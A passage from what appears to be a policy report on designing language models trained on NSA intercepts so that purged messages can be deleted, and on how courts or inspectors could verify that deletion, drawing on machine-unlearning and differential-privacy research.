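An agency can make deletion much easier by deciding, before training starts, which messages may affect which weights. It can keep some messages out, confine others to parts of the model that engineers can discard, or add noise so that no single message affects the weights much. It can also leave the messages in files and have the model retrieve them when needed. With separate modules or retrieval, the agency can delete a message's influence completely. Noise only limits that influence, and the limit weakens quickly when the agency has to purge many messages.

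| Design | A purged message's influence on the model | Main cost to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Train only on reviewed or masked messages | Never arises, if screening caught the message | Less training data, and screening errors |
| Train separate models on separate parts of the data | Gone once engineers retrain the affected model | Weaker models, all of which must run for each answer |
| Train one removable module per group of messages | Gone once engineers discard or retrain the module | Somewhat lower scores, and errors in choosing modules |
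| Reserve certain weights for certain data | Mostly gone, but traces can remain | Slower training |
| Add noise during training (differential privacy) | Remains, within a proven limit | A weaker model that learns few new facts |
| Retrieval | Gone once staff delete the file and its index entry | Slower answers, and no skills learned from the messages |
| Set an expiry date for the model | Remains until that date | Regular retraining |

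### Screening messages first

The NSA would have the least to remove later if analysts reviewed the messages before training, kept only those that meet the retention standards and masked unneeded names. But at 400 messages a day, one analyst would need 2,500 working days, or about ten years, to read a million. The remaining messages would also be unrepresentative of raw traffic. A model that sorts raw traffic has to recognize late invoices and family news, most of which reviewers would have discarded.

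Software is much faster, but it misses some target material and wrongly flags other material. Its recall is the share of the target material that it finds, and its precision is the share of flagged material that is a target. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology with 98 percent recall but only 44 percent precision. Using it meant removing more than 8 percent of the training data.

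Software that looks for Americans' details would have different error rates, but the biology figures give a sense of scale. If 50,000 of the million messages concerned U.S. persons, software with those error rates would miss 1,000 of them and flag about 111,000 messages, 62,000 of them wrongly.

If a tool that masks individual details finds each name, number or address 98 percent of the time, it has about a 90 percent chance (0.98⁵) of finding all the details in a message that contains five. Almost 5,000 of the 50,000 messages would keep at least one detail. The agency would have to measure the real rate on its own intercepts, which come in many languages and often contain misspellings.

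A masking tool also can't determine from a name whether someone is a U.S. person. Masking every name reduces what the model learns about the foreign targets, while masking only the names that staff have identified as belonging to U.S. persons misses people like the bookkeeper whose messages nobody has opened.

Masking also leaves the risk that someone could identify a person from context. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) cite several studies to support their view that simple anonymization does not protect people enough.

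Screening cannot catch a problem that nobody knows about yet. When the NSA trained its model, it had no reason to exclude the freight agent's messages from Houston or the 400 messages from the wrongly targeted account. Screening reduces the number of later deletions, but the agency still needs a way to make the ones that remain.

### Sharding

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed dividing the training data into separate parts, called shards, and training a model on each. The models never exchange updates. To answer a question, the system runs all of them and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. To delete a message, engineers retrain only the model whose shard contained it. This removes the message's influence exactly, because no other model was trained on it.

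Engineers can also divide each shard into slices. They add the slices to training one at a time and save the weights before each addition, so they can restart from the last version trained without the message. For a single deletion at a random place, slicing makes retraining at most 1.5 times as fast on average. The agency would have to store the saved versions and, after a purge, destroy every version trained on the message.

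The savings from sharding depend on where the purged messages fall. If engineers distribute messages at random over S shards, then K purged messages affect an expected share of

1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

of the shards. With 20 shards, the numbers are:

| Purged messages | Expected share of shards affected | Shards to retrain, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1 |
| 10 | 40% | 8 |
| 50 | 92% | 18.5 |
| 400 | Over 99.9999% | 20 |

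With 400 messages to delete, the chance that at least one shard contains none of them is about 1 in 40 million. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops reducing the amount of retraining once deletion requests exceed about three per shard, which would be 60 messages here.

If the NSA instead keeps each account's messages in one shard, the 400 messages affect only that shard, and engineers retrain one-twentieth of the system. Bourtoule and colleagues also suggest putting data that is likely to need deletion into small shards of its own. The NSA could do this with newly targeted accounts whose owners' locations are less certain. It would still have to look for copies and quotations in other shards.

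The experiments used classifiers, mostly for images. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, retraining was 4.63 times as fast for 8 deletions from a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions from a dataset of digit images. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder test with 1,000 image categories, retraining was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if it is among the model's five best guesses, fell by 19.45 percentage points.

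Accuracy fell less when training started from a model that someone else had trained on public data. When Bourtoule and colleagues adapted such a model to a new set of images using ten shards, accuracy fell by about four percentage points, or by less than one when the model was allowed five guesses per image. Fine-tuning a language model on intercepts is closer to this case.

The larger problem for a language model is that, with n shards, each answer takes n times the computation (*Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024)). For the 8-billion-parameter model, 20 shards would cut the six-hour retraining run to about 18 minutes if a purge affected only one shard. But the agency would have to run 20 models for every question an analyst asked, which is a poor exchange for the hours saved.

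Sharding would save more time for a model with 400 billion parameters that an agency trained from scratch. Retraining one of 20 shards on 10,000 chips would take about five days, instead of 104 for full retraining. That is within the 30 days the NSA has to destroy data after a final finding, but retraining eight of the shards would take about 42 days. Each model would also have learned from only a twentieth of the data, and the agency would need to run 20 very large models at once.

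### One module for each group of messages

Adapters avoid much of this expense because they share a single base model, which supplies most of the system's abilities. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate adapter for each group of documents and leaves the base model unchanged. When a user asks a question, a small program chooses the adapter that seems most relevant from those the user may access. To remove a document, engineers retrain the adapter for its group without that document.

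The researchers tested the system with four base models of about 7 billion parameters, using pages from 21 websites. They gave each model the first half of a document and measured its perplexity on the second half. With the right adapter, perplexity was between 1.4 and 2.9. After they removed the documents and retrained the adapter, it rose to between 11.9 and 25.8. Retraining one adapter took up to 80 times less computation than fine-tuning on everything.

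The low perplexity before removal partly measures memorization, because the researchers tested the adapters on documents from the adapters' own training data, after ten passes through it. The design makes deletion clean, but an adapter may readily reproduce the bookkeeper's email until someone deletes the adapter.

Choosing the adapter causes errors too. The program picked the correct one for 69 to 81 percent of documents. The correct adapter was among its top three at least 93 percent of the time, but blending three adapters badly damaged some models. Gemma's perplexity rose from 3.1 with one adapter to 1,456 with three. The program also learns from sample documents in each group, so a purge has to cover those samples and anything the program learned from them. Refitting the program takes little compute.

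To handle age-off, the NSA could train one adapter for each yearly certification. Since a year's messages age off together, staff could delete that year's adapter along with the files, without any retraining. The agency would have about six adapters in use at a time. It would still hold the files behind each one, which it would need in order to retrain an adapter after a purge.

Dividing the messages by year does not suit purges by account, because an account that the NSA targeted for three years could have messages in three or four adapters. The agency could split each year's messages into 20 groups by account, which would give 120 adapters. If the 400 messages fell in three of them, engineers would retrain about 2.5 percent of the system, which would take around nine minutes at the speed of the six-hour run. However, the selection program would have to choose among many more adapters than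 the 21 in the experiment, and answering a question about a whole smuggling network might require several at once.

*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes a way to remove a message's influence before retraining. Engineers train the adapter's layers one after another on successive slices of data. If a message in the third slice has to be deleted, they switch off the third layer and those trained after it, since only these can reflect the message. This works immediately but makes the model perform worse. It could help the NSA limit the use of an account's messages while officials decide whether targeting the account was proper.

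### Experts from separate owners

A larger module can hold more than an adapter can. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a language model in which each data source has its own expert, a block of weights that processes some of the tokens. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on public text. Each data owner then trained an expert beside a frozen copy of that model, without seeing anyone else's data. A router selects the experts for each token. Removing an expert and its entry in the router removes the data it was trained on, with no further training.

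The full version combined the public model with seven experts and had 37 billion parameters, so each expert added about 4.3 billion. An earlier test with three experts, for mathematics, code and educational text, compared the design with ordinary training on all the data together:

| Model | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| Separate experts, no router training after merging | 46.7 |
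| Separate experts, with router training | 47.8 |
| All data together, similar computation | 46.3 |
| All data together, about twice the computation | 51.5 |

The separate experts therefore scored 3.7 points lower than a model trained on the same amount of data without restrictions, but still far better than the public model. In the full version, removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on unrelated tasks.

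The extra router training complicates strict deletion. Shi and colleagues trained the router only on public text, but they used a classifier trained on each owner's private data to help choose text that resembled it. That choice could affect the router's entries for every expert. An agency that wanted no trace of a discarded source would have to repeat this step without that source, or skip the step and lose 1.1 points.

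A separate expert can still leak its training data while it is in use. Shi and colleagues gave models the start of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and tried to extract the rest, with ten attempts per document. They succeeded for 1.6 percent of documents with a model trained on the mathematics data, 0.7 percent with the combined model, and 0.1 percent with a model that had never seen the data. They advise owners of sensitive data to train their experts with differential privacy.

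Freezing the shared weights makes removal exact, but it is hard to keep them frozen when training a model to follow instructions or use tools. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) reports that a tool-use expert scored 20.3 with the shared layers frozen and 46.4 with them unfrozen. The developers therefore let each expert change its own copy of those layers and averaged the copies afterwards. If an agency then discarded one expert, that expert's data would still affect the average. Engineers could recalculate the average without that expert's copy, provided they had kept all the separate copies. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) tests removing experts from a merged model and recommends keeping the full average only where perfect unlearning is unnecessary.

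### Reserving weights inside one model

Engineers can also confine data to chosen weights within an ordinary model. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, did this by controlling which weights each training example could update. Shilov and colleagues developed a version that works as follows:

1. Engineers reserve a small set of weights for the data they may want to remove.
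2. When training on an example with that label, the program updates only the reserved weights.
3. When training on an example that is clearly something else, it switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
4. It trains on uncertain examples normally, using and updating all the weights.
5. To remove the labeled data, engineers set the reserved weights to zero.

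The method's main advantage is that it tolerates labeling mistakes. In tests on small models, unlabeled examples of the target material still mostly changed the reserved weights. That would help an agency whose classifier missed some messages about Americans, because removing the reserved weights would also remove part of those messages' influence.

Shilov and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. For the same degree of removal, their method kept more general knowledge than filtering out the biology articles, but learning general knowledge took 6 percent more computation. Restoring the lost biology took 92 million tokens of further training, compared with 13 million after removal by representation misdirection, a method for models that are already trained.

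This is still not exact deletion. When the program trains on an uncertain example, it calculates the changes to the ordinary weights with the reserved weights switched on, so some influence can pass from the labeled data into the rest of the model. The method removes a whole category, so deleting the bookkeeper's email would also delete everything else in the same reserved weights.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) assigns each text its own pattern of reserved neurons. Every copy of a text needs the same label. When half of the labels were inconsistent, the method isolated memorized text less well. Emails would be hard to label consistently because replies quote earlier messages.

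### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the result of training. Let D be the training set, D′ the same set without one message, and R any set of possible models. Training satisfies the definition if

P(training on D gives a model in R) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in R) + δ

and if the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε means stronger protection. In the pure form of the definition, δ is zero.

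Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that the bookkeeper's email was in the training set, then studies the model. With ε = 2, the odds can rise from 1:1 to at most e² : 1, or about 7.39:1. Her estimate can therefore rise from 50 percent to at most

7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 1) ≈ 88 percent.

If she had started at 1 percent, she could reach about 7 percent.

The usual training method adds two steps to ordinary training. For each message in a batch, the program calculates the gradient g and shortens it if its length exceeds a limit C. It then adds random noise to the total before changing the weights:

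ĝ = g ÷ max(1, length of g ÷ C)

w(new) = w(old) − η · (sum of all ĝ + noise) ÷ B

Here B is the number of messages in the batch. The first step limits how much any one message can change the weights, and the noise hides a change of that size. A separate calculation gives ε from the amount of noise, the sampling of batches and the number of training steps.

This definition has the same form as the standard for approximate removal. If a model's training met the definition, the agency could purge one message, leave the weights unchanged, and still satisfy the removal standard with the same ε and δ. But ε = 2 is loose, because it would let the chance that training produces a model that completes the invoice number rise from 2 percent to 14.8 percent.

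The protection is also much weaker for groups. Each additional message can multiply the probability by e^ε, so the basic bound for k messages is kε. For the 400 messages it is 400 × 2 = 800, and e^800 has 348 digits. A bound that large does not rule out near certainty that the messages were in the training set. To get ε = 2 for all 400 together under this bound, the agency would need ε = 0.005 for each message. The bound is even less useful at age-off, when the agency must delete an entire year's messages.

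Bourtoule and colleagues reject differential privacy as a means of deletion because it removes a message's influence entirely only when ε is zero, and a model trained with ε = 0 could not learn anything from its data. Feldman's claim that noise prevents a model from encoding identifiable information is too strong, because information that appears in enough messages can still affect the model.

### What VaultGemma guarantees

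In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They ran the standard 50-token test on about a million passages from the training data and found no exact or approximate memorization. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed detectable memorization, although Google had filtered certain personal information from the data for Gemma 2.

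The guarantee covers sequences, not people or documents. A long document can fill several sequences, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. Repeated sequences count separately, so the basic formula gives ε = 14 for seven copies. The value of δ grows as well. Under the standard formula,

δ for k sequences = δ · (e^(kε) − 1) ÷ (e^ε − 1),

it exceeds 1 at 13 sequences, at which point the bound says nothing. More precise calculations for this training method give better limits, but they do not turn a guarantee for one sequence into an equally strong one for hundreds.

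The noise made the model considerably less capable than Gemma 3 1B, its ordinary counterpart. It performed more like GPT-2, which dates from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

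Large batches help because they make the noise small compared with the combined effect of the messages. VaultGemma's batches averaged about 518,000 sequences. The NSA's million messages would fill only about two such batches, so the agency would have to accept more noise relative to the signal, a weaker guarantee or fewer training steps.

### Protection for whole accounts

To cover the 400 messages, the NSA would have to make the account the unit of protection instead of the message. D′ would then be the training set without anything from that account. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how to train this way. The program draws a batch of accounts, takes some messages from each and averages the gradients for each account. It then limits the length of each account's average and adds noise. An account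 with 400 messages gets the same ε as an account with one.

In a test of protection by sender on the Enron emails, half of the senders had two records or fewer, but the most prolific had 5,049. With ε = 2 for each record, the basic bound for that sender would be ε = 10,098, so a per-message guarantee would have given that sender almost no protection.

One approach in the study limited each sender to ten records and added enough noise to protect all ten together. Perplexity on the Enron emails rose from 19.5 without noise to 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1. The model, GPT-2 small, had only 125 million parameters, so a modern model might lose less. Still, *DP-SelFT* (2026) describes a substantial loss of usefulness as common in private fine-tuning. Its method tries to reduce the loss by training only selected layers, but choosing them using private data uses up part of the privacy allowance.

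The agency would also have to decide whose data to protect as a unit. Protection for the freight agent's account would cover the bookkeeper's email to him, but not her emails to other targets or a copy of the same email in another account. To protect her, the agency should treat everything from or about her as one unit, which it cannot assemble without first identifying her in unreviewed messages.

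Differential privacy can also make a model's writing less accurate. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles about subjects that included new AI products, then had it write its own. Software checked each claim against the original article. On average, 37.7 percent of the claims were correct when the model was trained without noise, 33.8 percent at ε = 16 and 31.6 percent at ε = 8. The original model, which had never seen the articles, scored 32.9 percent, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 produced no measurable gain in accuracy.

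In another experiment, they trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional place, in 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, the model learned a fact only if it appeared at least 60 times in each pass. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none, even after 900 appearances. The model and dataset were small, so larger runs may do better.

How useful such a model is to the NSA depends on what the agency uses it for. An analyst who wants to know which companies ship parts for the freight agent needs the uncommon facts that noise tends to hide, and may get false answers instead. Translation relies mainly on patterns that recur across thousands of accounts. Ramesh and colleagues also found that private fine-tuning left knowledge from earlier, ordinary training largely intact.

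### Retrieval

With retrieval, the existing deletion rules still work because the emails stay in files and never change the model's weights. Staff can find an account's 400 messages by their identifiers and block them while officials review the targeting, and the model can stay in service.

If engineers train the search program on intercepts, its weights will reflect those messages, and deleting the files may not be enough. An agency that wants deletion to depend only on files should use a search program trained on other text. It must also keep the emails and the model's answers out of later training.

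Retrieval adds delay and needs well-maintained databases, as Feldman notes. Fleshman and colleagues point out that a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, whereas their adapters covered an average of more than 50 million tokens each. The model cannot use a relevant email if the search program misses it, and models tend to make less use of documents in the middle of a long input. Training on thousands of messages might also teach a model to follow an unfamiliar dialect or a trade's private slang, which retrieval does not do.

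An agency could use fine-tuning for language skills and retrieval for facts. It might train an adapter on reviewed messages, or with differential privacy for each account, and leave the names, dates and invoices in the retrieval store. The noise added by differential privacy would then do less harm, because the model would not rely on its weights for rare facts.

*Models Designed to Forget* (2026) builds a similar division into the model itself. During training, the model learns to keep what is specific to each example in a separate memory, and engineers can then remove an example almost instantly by deleting its key. But the evidence for removal comes from membership tests on the model's outputs, and there is no formal guarantee that the ordinary weights hold nothing about the example.

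### Models that expire with their data

The simplest design for age-off is to retire the whole model when its oldest training data reaches the retention limit. Engineers need no special training method, only a record of the data's dates. This design would not reduce the model's initial quality, but the agency would have to train a replacement before each deadline.

The oldest data in a model's training set determines how long the agency can keep the model. Suppose the NSA holds six yearly batches of raw messages, and the oldest has one year left. The agency must retire a model trained on all six within a year. Leaving out the oldest batch would let it keep the model for two years, and leaving out the two oldest would allow three. Retraining a fine-tuned model each year would take hours or days of computing, plus testing, so the agency could reasonably use all six batches. For a model that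 takes months to train, it would make more sense to use only the newer batches.

If the *Government Surveillance Reform Act* gave each message its own deadline, the agency would have to delete an adapter trained on a year of messages when the first one expired, up to a year before the last. Monthly adapters would shorten that gap to at most a month, but the agency would need about 60 of them to cover five years.

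An expiry date does not help with a purge, which can come at any time. The date also has to apply to every copy of the model and to anything built from it. If the CIA merges an NSA adapter into its own model, or trains a new model on the adapter's answers, the CIA's model will still carry some of the adapter's influence after the original is deleted in April 2030. The agencies would have to record those later models and give them the same expiry date.

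## Whether an overseer can verify deletion from weights

Inspectors can check that the NSA deleted an email by searching the database, the backups and other agencies' copies for the email's identifier. They cannot search a model's weights that way. If the agency reports that it removed an Ohio bookkeeper's email from a model, inspectors can see that the weights have changed, but retraining changes them even when nobody removes anything. Inspectors can sometimes show that an email still affects a model, but to establish that it does not, they need evidence of how the agency trained the model.

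### The same weights from different data

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that training can produce the same weights with or without a given record, such as an email. Each training step changes the weights according to the average gradient of a batch of texts, and different batches can have almost the same average. Suppose a model's owner has logged every batch and the weights after each step. For each step that used the email, the owner could look for a batch of other messages that produces nearly the same change and log that batch instead. This would remove the email from the log without changing the model's weights. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

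The edited log can pass a check called proof of learning. A verifier takes the saved weights from before a step, repeats the step with the batch in the log, and accepts the result if it is close enough to the next saved weights. The same model then has two logs that pass, one with the email and one without. Thudi and colleagues conclude that "unlearned" describes the procedure someone followed, which cannot be determined from the weights.

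They compare the model to a Lego castle built with friends' bricks. If one friend wants a brick back and the builder has an identical unused brick from another friend, the builder can hand over the spare and leave the castle alone. Similarly, if the NSA holds an identical second copy of the bookkeeper's email, collected from a foreign cable, training on either copy can give exactly the same weights.

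The mathematical argument uses the fact that averages vary less as batches grow. Let σ² be the variance of the gradient from one message, added up over all the weights. For a batch of b messages, the chance that the average lies at least ε from its expected value is at most σ²/(bε²). Two independent batches therefore lie within 2ε of each other with a probability of at least

(1 − σ²/(bε²))²

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 81 percent for batches of 1,000 and 98 percent for batches of 10,000.

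The proof assumes that training averages over batches, that the data come independently from one source, and that the verifier tolerates some error. The general result also assumes that the owner can choose the batch size and collect unlimited data. The proof shows that substitute batches exist, but not how to find them. Thudi and colleagues found substitutes with errors of about one millionth in experiments on a small network that reads handwritten digits, but they did not test language models.

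In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) replied that such forgeries are easy to detect. Repeating a training step can give slightly different weights because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order. The errors from known forging methods were often several orders of magnitude larger than these differences, so a verifier can set the tolerance low enough to reject them. Suliman and colleagues also describe Baluta and colleagues' stricter position, that verifiers should accept no error at all, but consider it unrealistic when the original hardware and software are unavailable.

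The NSA could keep its hardware and software available for inspectors. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so a zero-error check looks practical for a fine-tuned model. But this only helps verify the training log, because an inspector who has just the weights has no steps to repeat.

### What membership tests can show

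Without a log, inspectors could turn to membership inference, which tests whether a text was in a model's training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued that researchers should judge these tests by how many training texts they identify at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1 percent of unseen texts wrongly flagged as training data. A test can have good average accuracy and still be unable to identify any text with confidence.

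*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes a test for whether a text was used to fine-tune a model. The test compares the log-probabilities that the fine-tuned and original models assign to the correct token wherever the fine-tuned model predicts a different one. The score is the sum of the increases after fine-tuning divided by the sum of the decreases. A high score suggests that the model was trained on the text, because training tends to raise the correct tokens' probabilities even where the model still prefers another token. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with an adapter trained on short news items, the test identified 46.7 percent of training texts at a 1 percent false-positive rate.

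Suppose the NSA says it trained a replacement model without any of its original million messages, but 400 of them ended up in the new training set. Before the agency destroys the files, inspectors test each of the million messages to see whether the model was trained on it. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, the test wrongly flags 9,996 of the 999,600 unused messages. It correctly flags about 187 of the 400, so fewer than 2 percent of the flagged messages were in the training data.

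Ilić and colleagues' results on longer news articles, with the same Llama model, show how much the outcome depends on the kind of fine-tuning:

| Weights trained | False-positive rate | Caught, of 400 | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 396 | 9,996 | 3.8% |
| All | 0.1% | 392 | 1,000 | 28% |
| Adapter only | 1% | 70 | 9,996 | 0.7% |
| Adapter only | 0.1% | 17 | 1,000 | 1.7% |

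The test is more useful when inspectors already know which messages to examine. If the NSA claims to have retrained the model without the 400 messages, inspectors can test only those. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, they would expect about four false alarms, so 187 flags would be strong evidence that the removal had failed.

That inference is safe only if the 1 percent rate holds for these messages. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that membership tests often flag unseen items that resemble training items. They imagine an auditor presenting such a test to a judge, and the accused organization discrediting it by showing how often it wrongly flags similar items. If the 400 messages resemble others that the NSA lawfully kept, the test could flag many of them even if the model had been retrained without any of the 400.

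Results for single messages are also unstable. Hayes and colleagues tested a model trained on half of a pool of texts, using 128 comparison models to rank the texts by how much they looked like training data. Of the 1,000 ranked highest, 287 had not been in the training data. For many texts, the result was close to random and could change with the order of the training batches.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove*. To measure how often a test would wrongly flag the bookkeeper's email, someone has to train comparison models without it and count how many still give it such a suspicious score. Testing other emails does not measure this, because hers may be easy to predict. Outsiders cannot train those comparison models for a large commercial model whose training data they do not know, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that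 these tests cannot prove that its developer used a particular item.

The objection is weaker for a model that the NSA fine-tuned itself, because the agency has the data and can repeat the run. If none of 300 models trained without the email scored as high as the suspect model, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that the false-positive rate was below 1 percent. At six hours on eight chips per model, training all 300 would take 75 days, or three days on 200 chips. That is a lot of computing for one email, but it is reasonable when a purge is disputed.

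A negative result is weaker evidence, since the adapter tests missed most of the training texts in the longer articles. An owner can also make a model pass without removing anything. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) got models past output-based tests about 97 percent of the time without changing the models' internal representations. Their method compares those representations before and after the claimed removal, and rejected more than 99 percent of the models altered to pass falsely. But they tested only image classifiers, and the method needs both the old model and the deleted data, which the NSA may have to destroy.

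### Evidence from the training process

Better evidence is available if the agency prepares for inspection before it trains the model.

| Evidence | Must start before the original training? | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted markers | Yes | Usable now |
| Signed training log | Yes | Research system for models up to 2 billion parameters |
| Re-running sampled steps | Yes | Prototype for fine-tuning |
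| Cryptographic proof of training | Yes | Too slow for a whole large run |
| Secure hardware | Yes | Available for AI chips, but research systems use it mainly to check samples |
| Supervised retraining | No | Practical for fine-tuned models |

**Planted markers** avoid the need for comparison models. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a random nine-digit number to a document, then ranking the model's loss on that number against its loss on the alternatives. If the number had no influence on training, each of the billion possible numbers is equally likely to have been the one added, so the chance that it has one of the k lowest losses among |X| possibilities is at most k/|X|. The chance of ranking in the top 1,000 of a billion is at most one in a million.

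Inspectors could plant a different marker in the records of each targeted account. If an account's marker still ranked near the top after a purge, some of that account's records would still be affecting the model. A marker's disappearance would prove less, because an agency that knew the marker could remove it without removing the effect of the account's other records. Each marker would probably need several copies, since Tan and colleagues' adapters stored little of an identifier that appeared once. The NSA would also have to keep the planted records away from analysts, who might mistake them for intelligence.

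**Signed training logs** are a more direct way to check what a model was trained on. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a system that records fingerprints of the training data and of the weights before and after each update. It signs the entries and links them in a chain, so nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. Inspectors can then check whether a particular text was in the training data. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent.

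The system depends on the trainer being unable to tamper with the logging component, which is hard to guarantee when the agency under inspection runs the computers. A signature also cannot show that the recorded training took place. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) states this limit for a simpler ledger, whose checks show only that nobody altered the records.

An auditor can test whether the log is true by re-running a sample of the steps. In Xia and colleagues' system, the trainer seals the records and periodic copies of the weights before the auditor chooses which steps to repeat. The fewer false steps there are, the more steps the auditor needs to check. Checking ten of 200 steps at random has a 5 percent chance of finding a false step if there is only one, and a 41 percent chance of finding at least one if there are ten.

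The difference is greater for the NSA's two purges. If the agency trained on a million messages in batches of 1,000, three passes would take 3,000 steps. The 400 messages would affect about 990 of those steps, so if the agency falsely claimed to have left them out, checking ten steps at random would expose the claim about 98 percent of the time. The bookkeeper's email would affect only three steps, and the same check would have about a 1 percent chance of exposing a false claim. Inspectors would have to repeat about 63 percent of the run to have a 95 percent chance, so they might as well repeat all of it.

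Xia and colleagues also tried focusing on steps with unusual losses or weight changes. They found 9 of 15 steps with altered learning rates this way, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. One ordinary email added to a batch of 1,000 would probably be just as hard to spot.

**Cryptographic proofs** could help where inspectors are not allowed to read the intercepts. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing the data behind it. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model. They cite an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove each step for a much smaller image network.

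Proofs for adapters take less computation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) links the proof to a fixed list of training data and its sources, so inspectors can also trace where the data came from. With a small adapter, proving a 2,048-token training step took about 17 seconds, and checking the proof took milliseconds. At that speed, three passes through the NSA's 500 million tokens would take about 142 days to prove, unless the agency divided the work among many machines. *zkUnlearner* (2025) adds defenses against forging by making the choice of batches verifiably random and checking for remaining items whose effect on the weights closely matches that of the deleted one.

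Liang and colleagues prove only the score that a particular model achieves on text the auditor selects. The trainer must commit to the weights before seeing the text. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. A board could use such a proof to confirm that the NSA had run a membership test on the model in service and not on a substitute, but the proof would not make the test itself more reliable.

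**Secure hardware** isolates a program from the rest of the computer and issues a signed report of which program is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this protection now covers AI chips and the links between them. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that running an 8-billion-parameter model this way is less than 7 percent slower, and that organizations can also use the protection for training. However, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that most secure hardware in use is in ordinary processors, where training a large model is often impractical. The systems in that paper and in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore train on ordinary chips and use secure processors to recheck samples.

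A report that the right program ran does not show that it used the right data. The NSA could have the protected program compare every message with the purge list before training and sign the result, but inspectors would still need to know that the list included copies and quotations of the purged messages.

Supervised retraining is the most practical choice for a fine-tuned model. Inspectors check the new training set against the purge list, watch the agency start retraining from the original model, and take a fingerprint of the finished weights to compare later with the model in service. A second team can repeat the six-hour run to see whether it produces the same weights, but it must do so before more of the training messages reach their age limit.

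Inspectors could check a model that takes months to train by repeating selected parts of the training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes doing this in a data center that both sides trust, using a complete record of the run, and estimates that this method could verify practically every property, including the data. It also estimates that chips that log weights themselves are one to five years away. A U.S. court or board has an easier task than rival governments, because inspectors with security clearances could work on the agency's own machines.

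### The record a court or board would need

None of these methods helps if inspectors do not know which models to examine. A usable record for the wrongly targeted account would look something like this:

| Part of the record | Entry for the 400 messages |
|---|---|
| Training data | Identifiers for all one million messages, with their accounts and age-off dates, and fingerprints of the original model and the finished weights |
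| Event | The Justice Department's notice, the final finding of improper targeting and the deadline for destruction |
| Method | A new fine-tuning run without the 400 messages or quotations from them, with the program and settings |
| Test result | The version tested, the prompts, the false-positive rate and how staff measured it, and the comparison models' scores |
| Copies | Every copy, compressed version and later model, with its holder and the date of its replacement |

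The list has to identify individual messages, and the existing registry and a report of the kind S. 4402 would require may not do so. The Master Purge List already keeps identifiers after the messages are destroyed.

The test result needs to be reported in the same detail. "No leakage found" could mean that staff tried one prompt on a model no longer in use. A judge could evaluate a report that the test flagged five of the 400 messages, compared with an average of four for models never trained on them.

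### Copies and models built from the original

The NSA could prove that it made a clean model and still have the old one. *ZK-APEX* (2025), which describes a system for proving that a device's owner ran an unlearning procedure correctly, leaves this problem out of scope because an archived copy of the earlier model may remain on the device. Inspectors can look for such copies as they would for any other file. They can search for the old model's fingerprint, but compressing the model or training it further changes the fingerprint.

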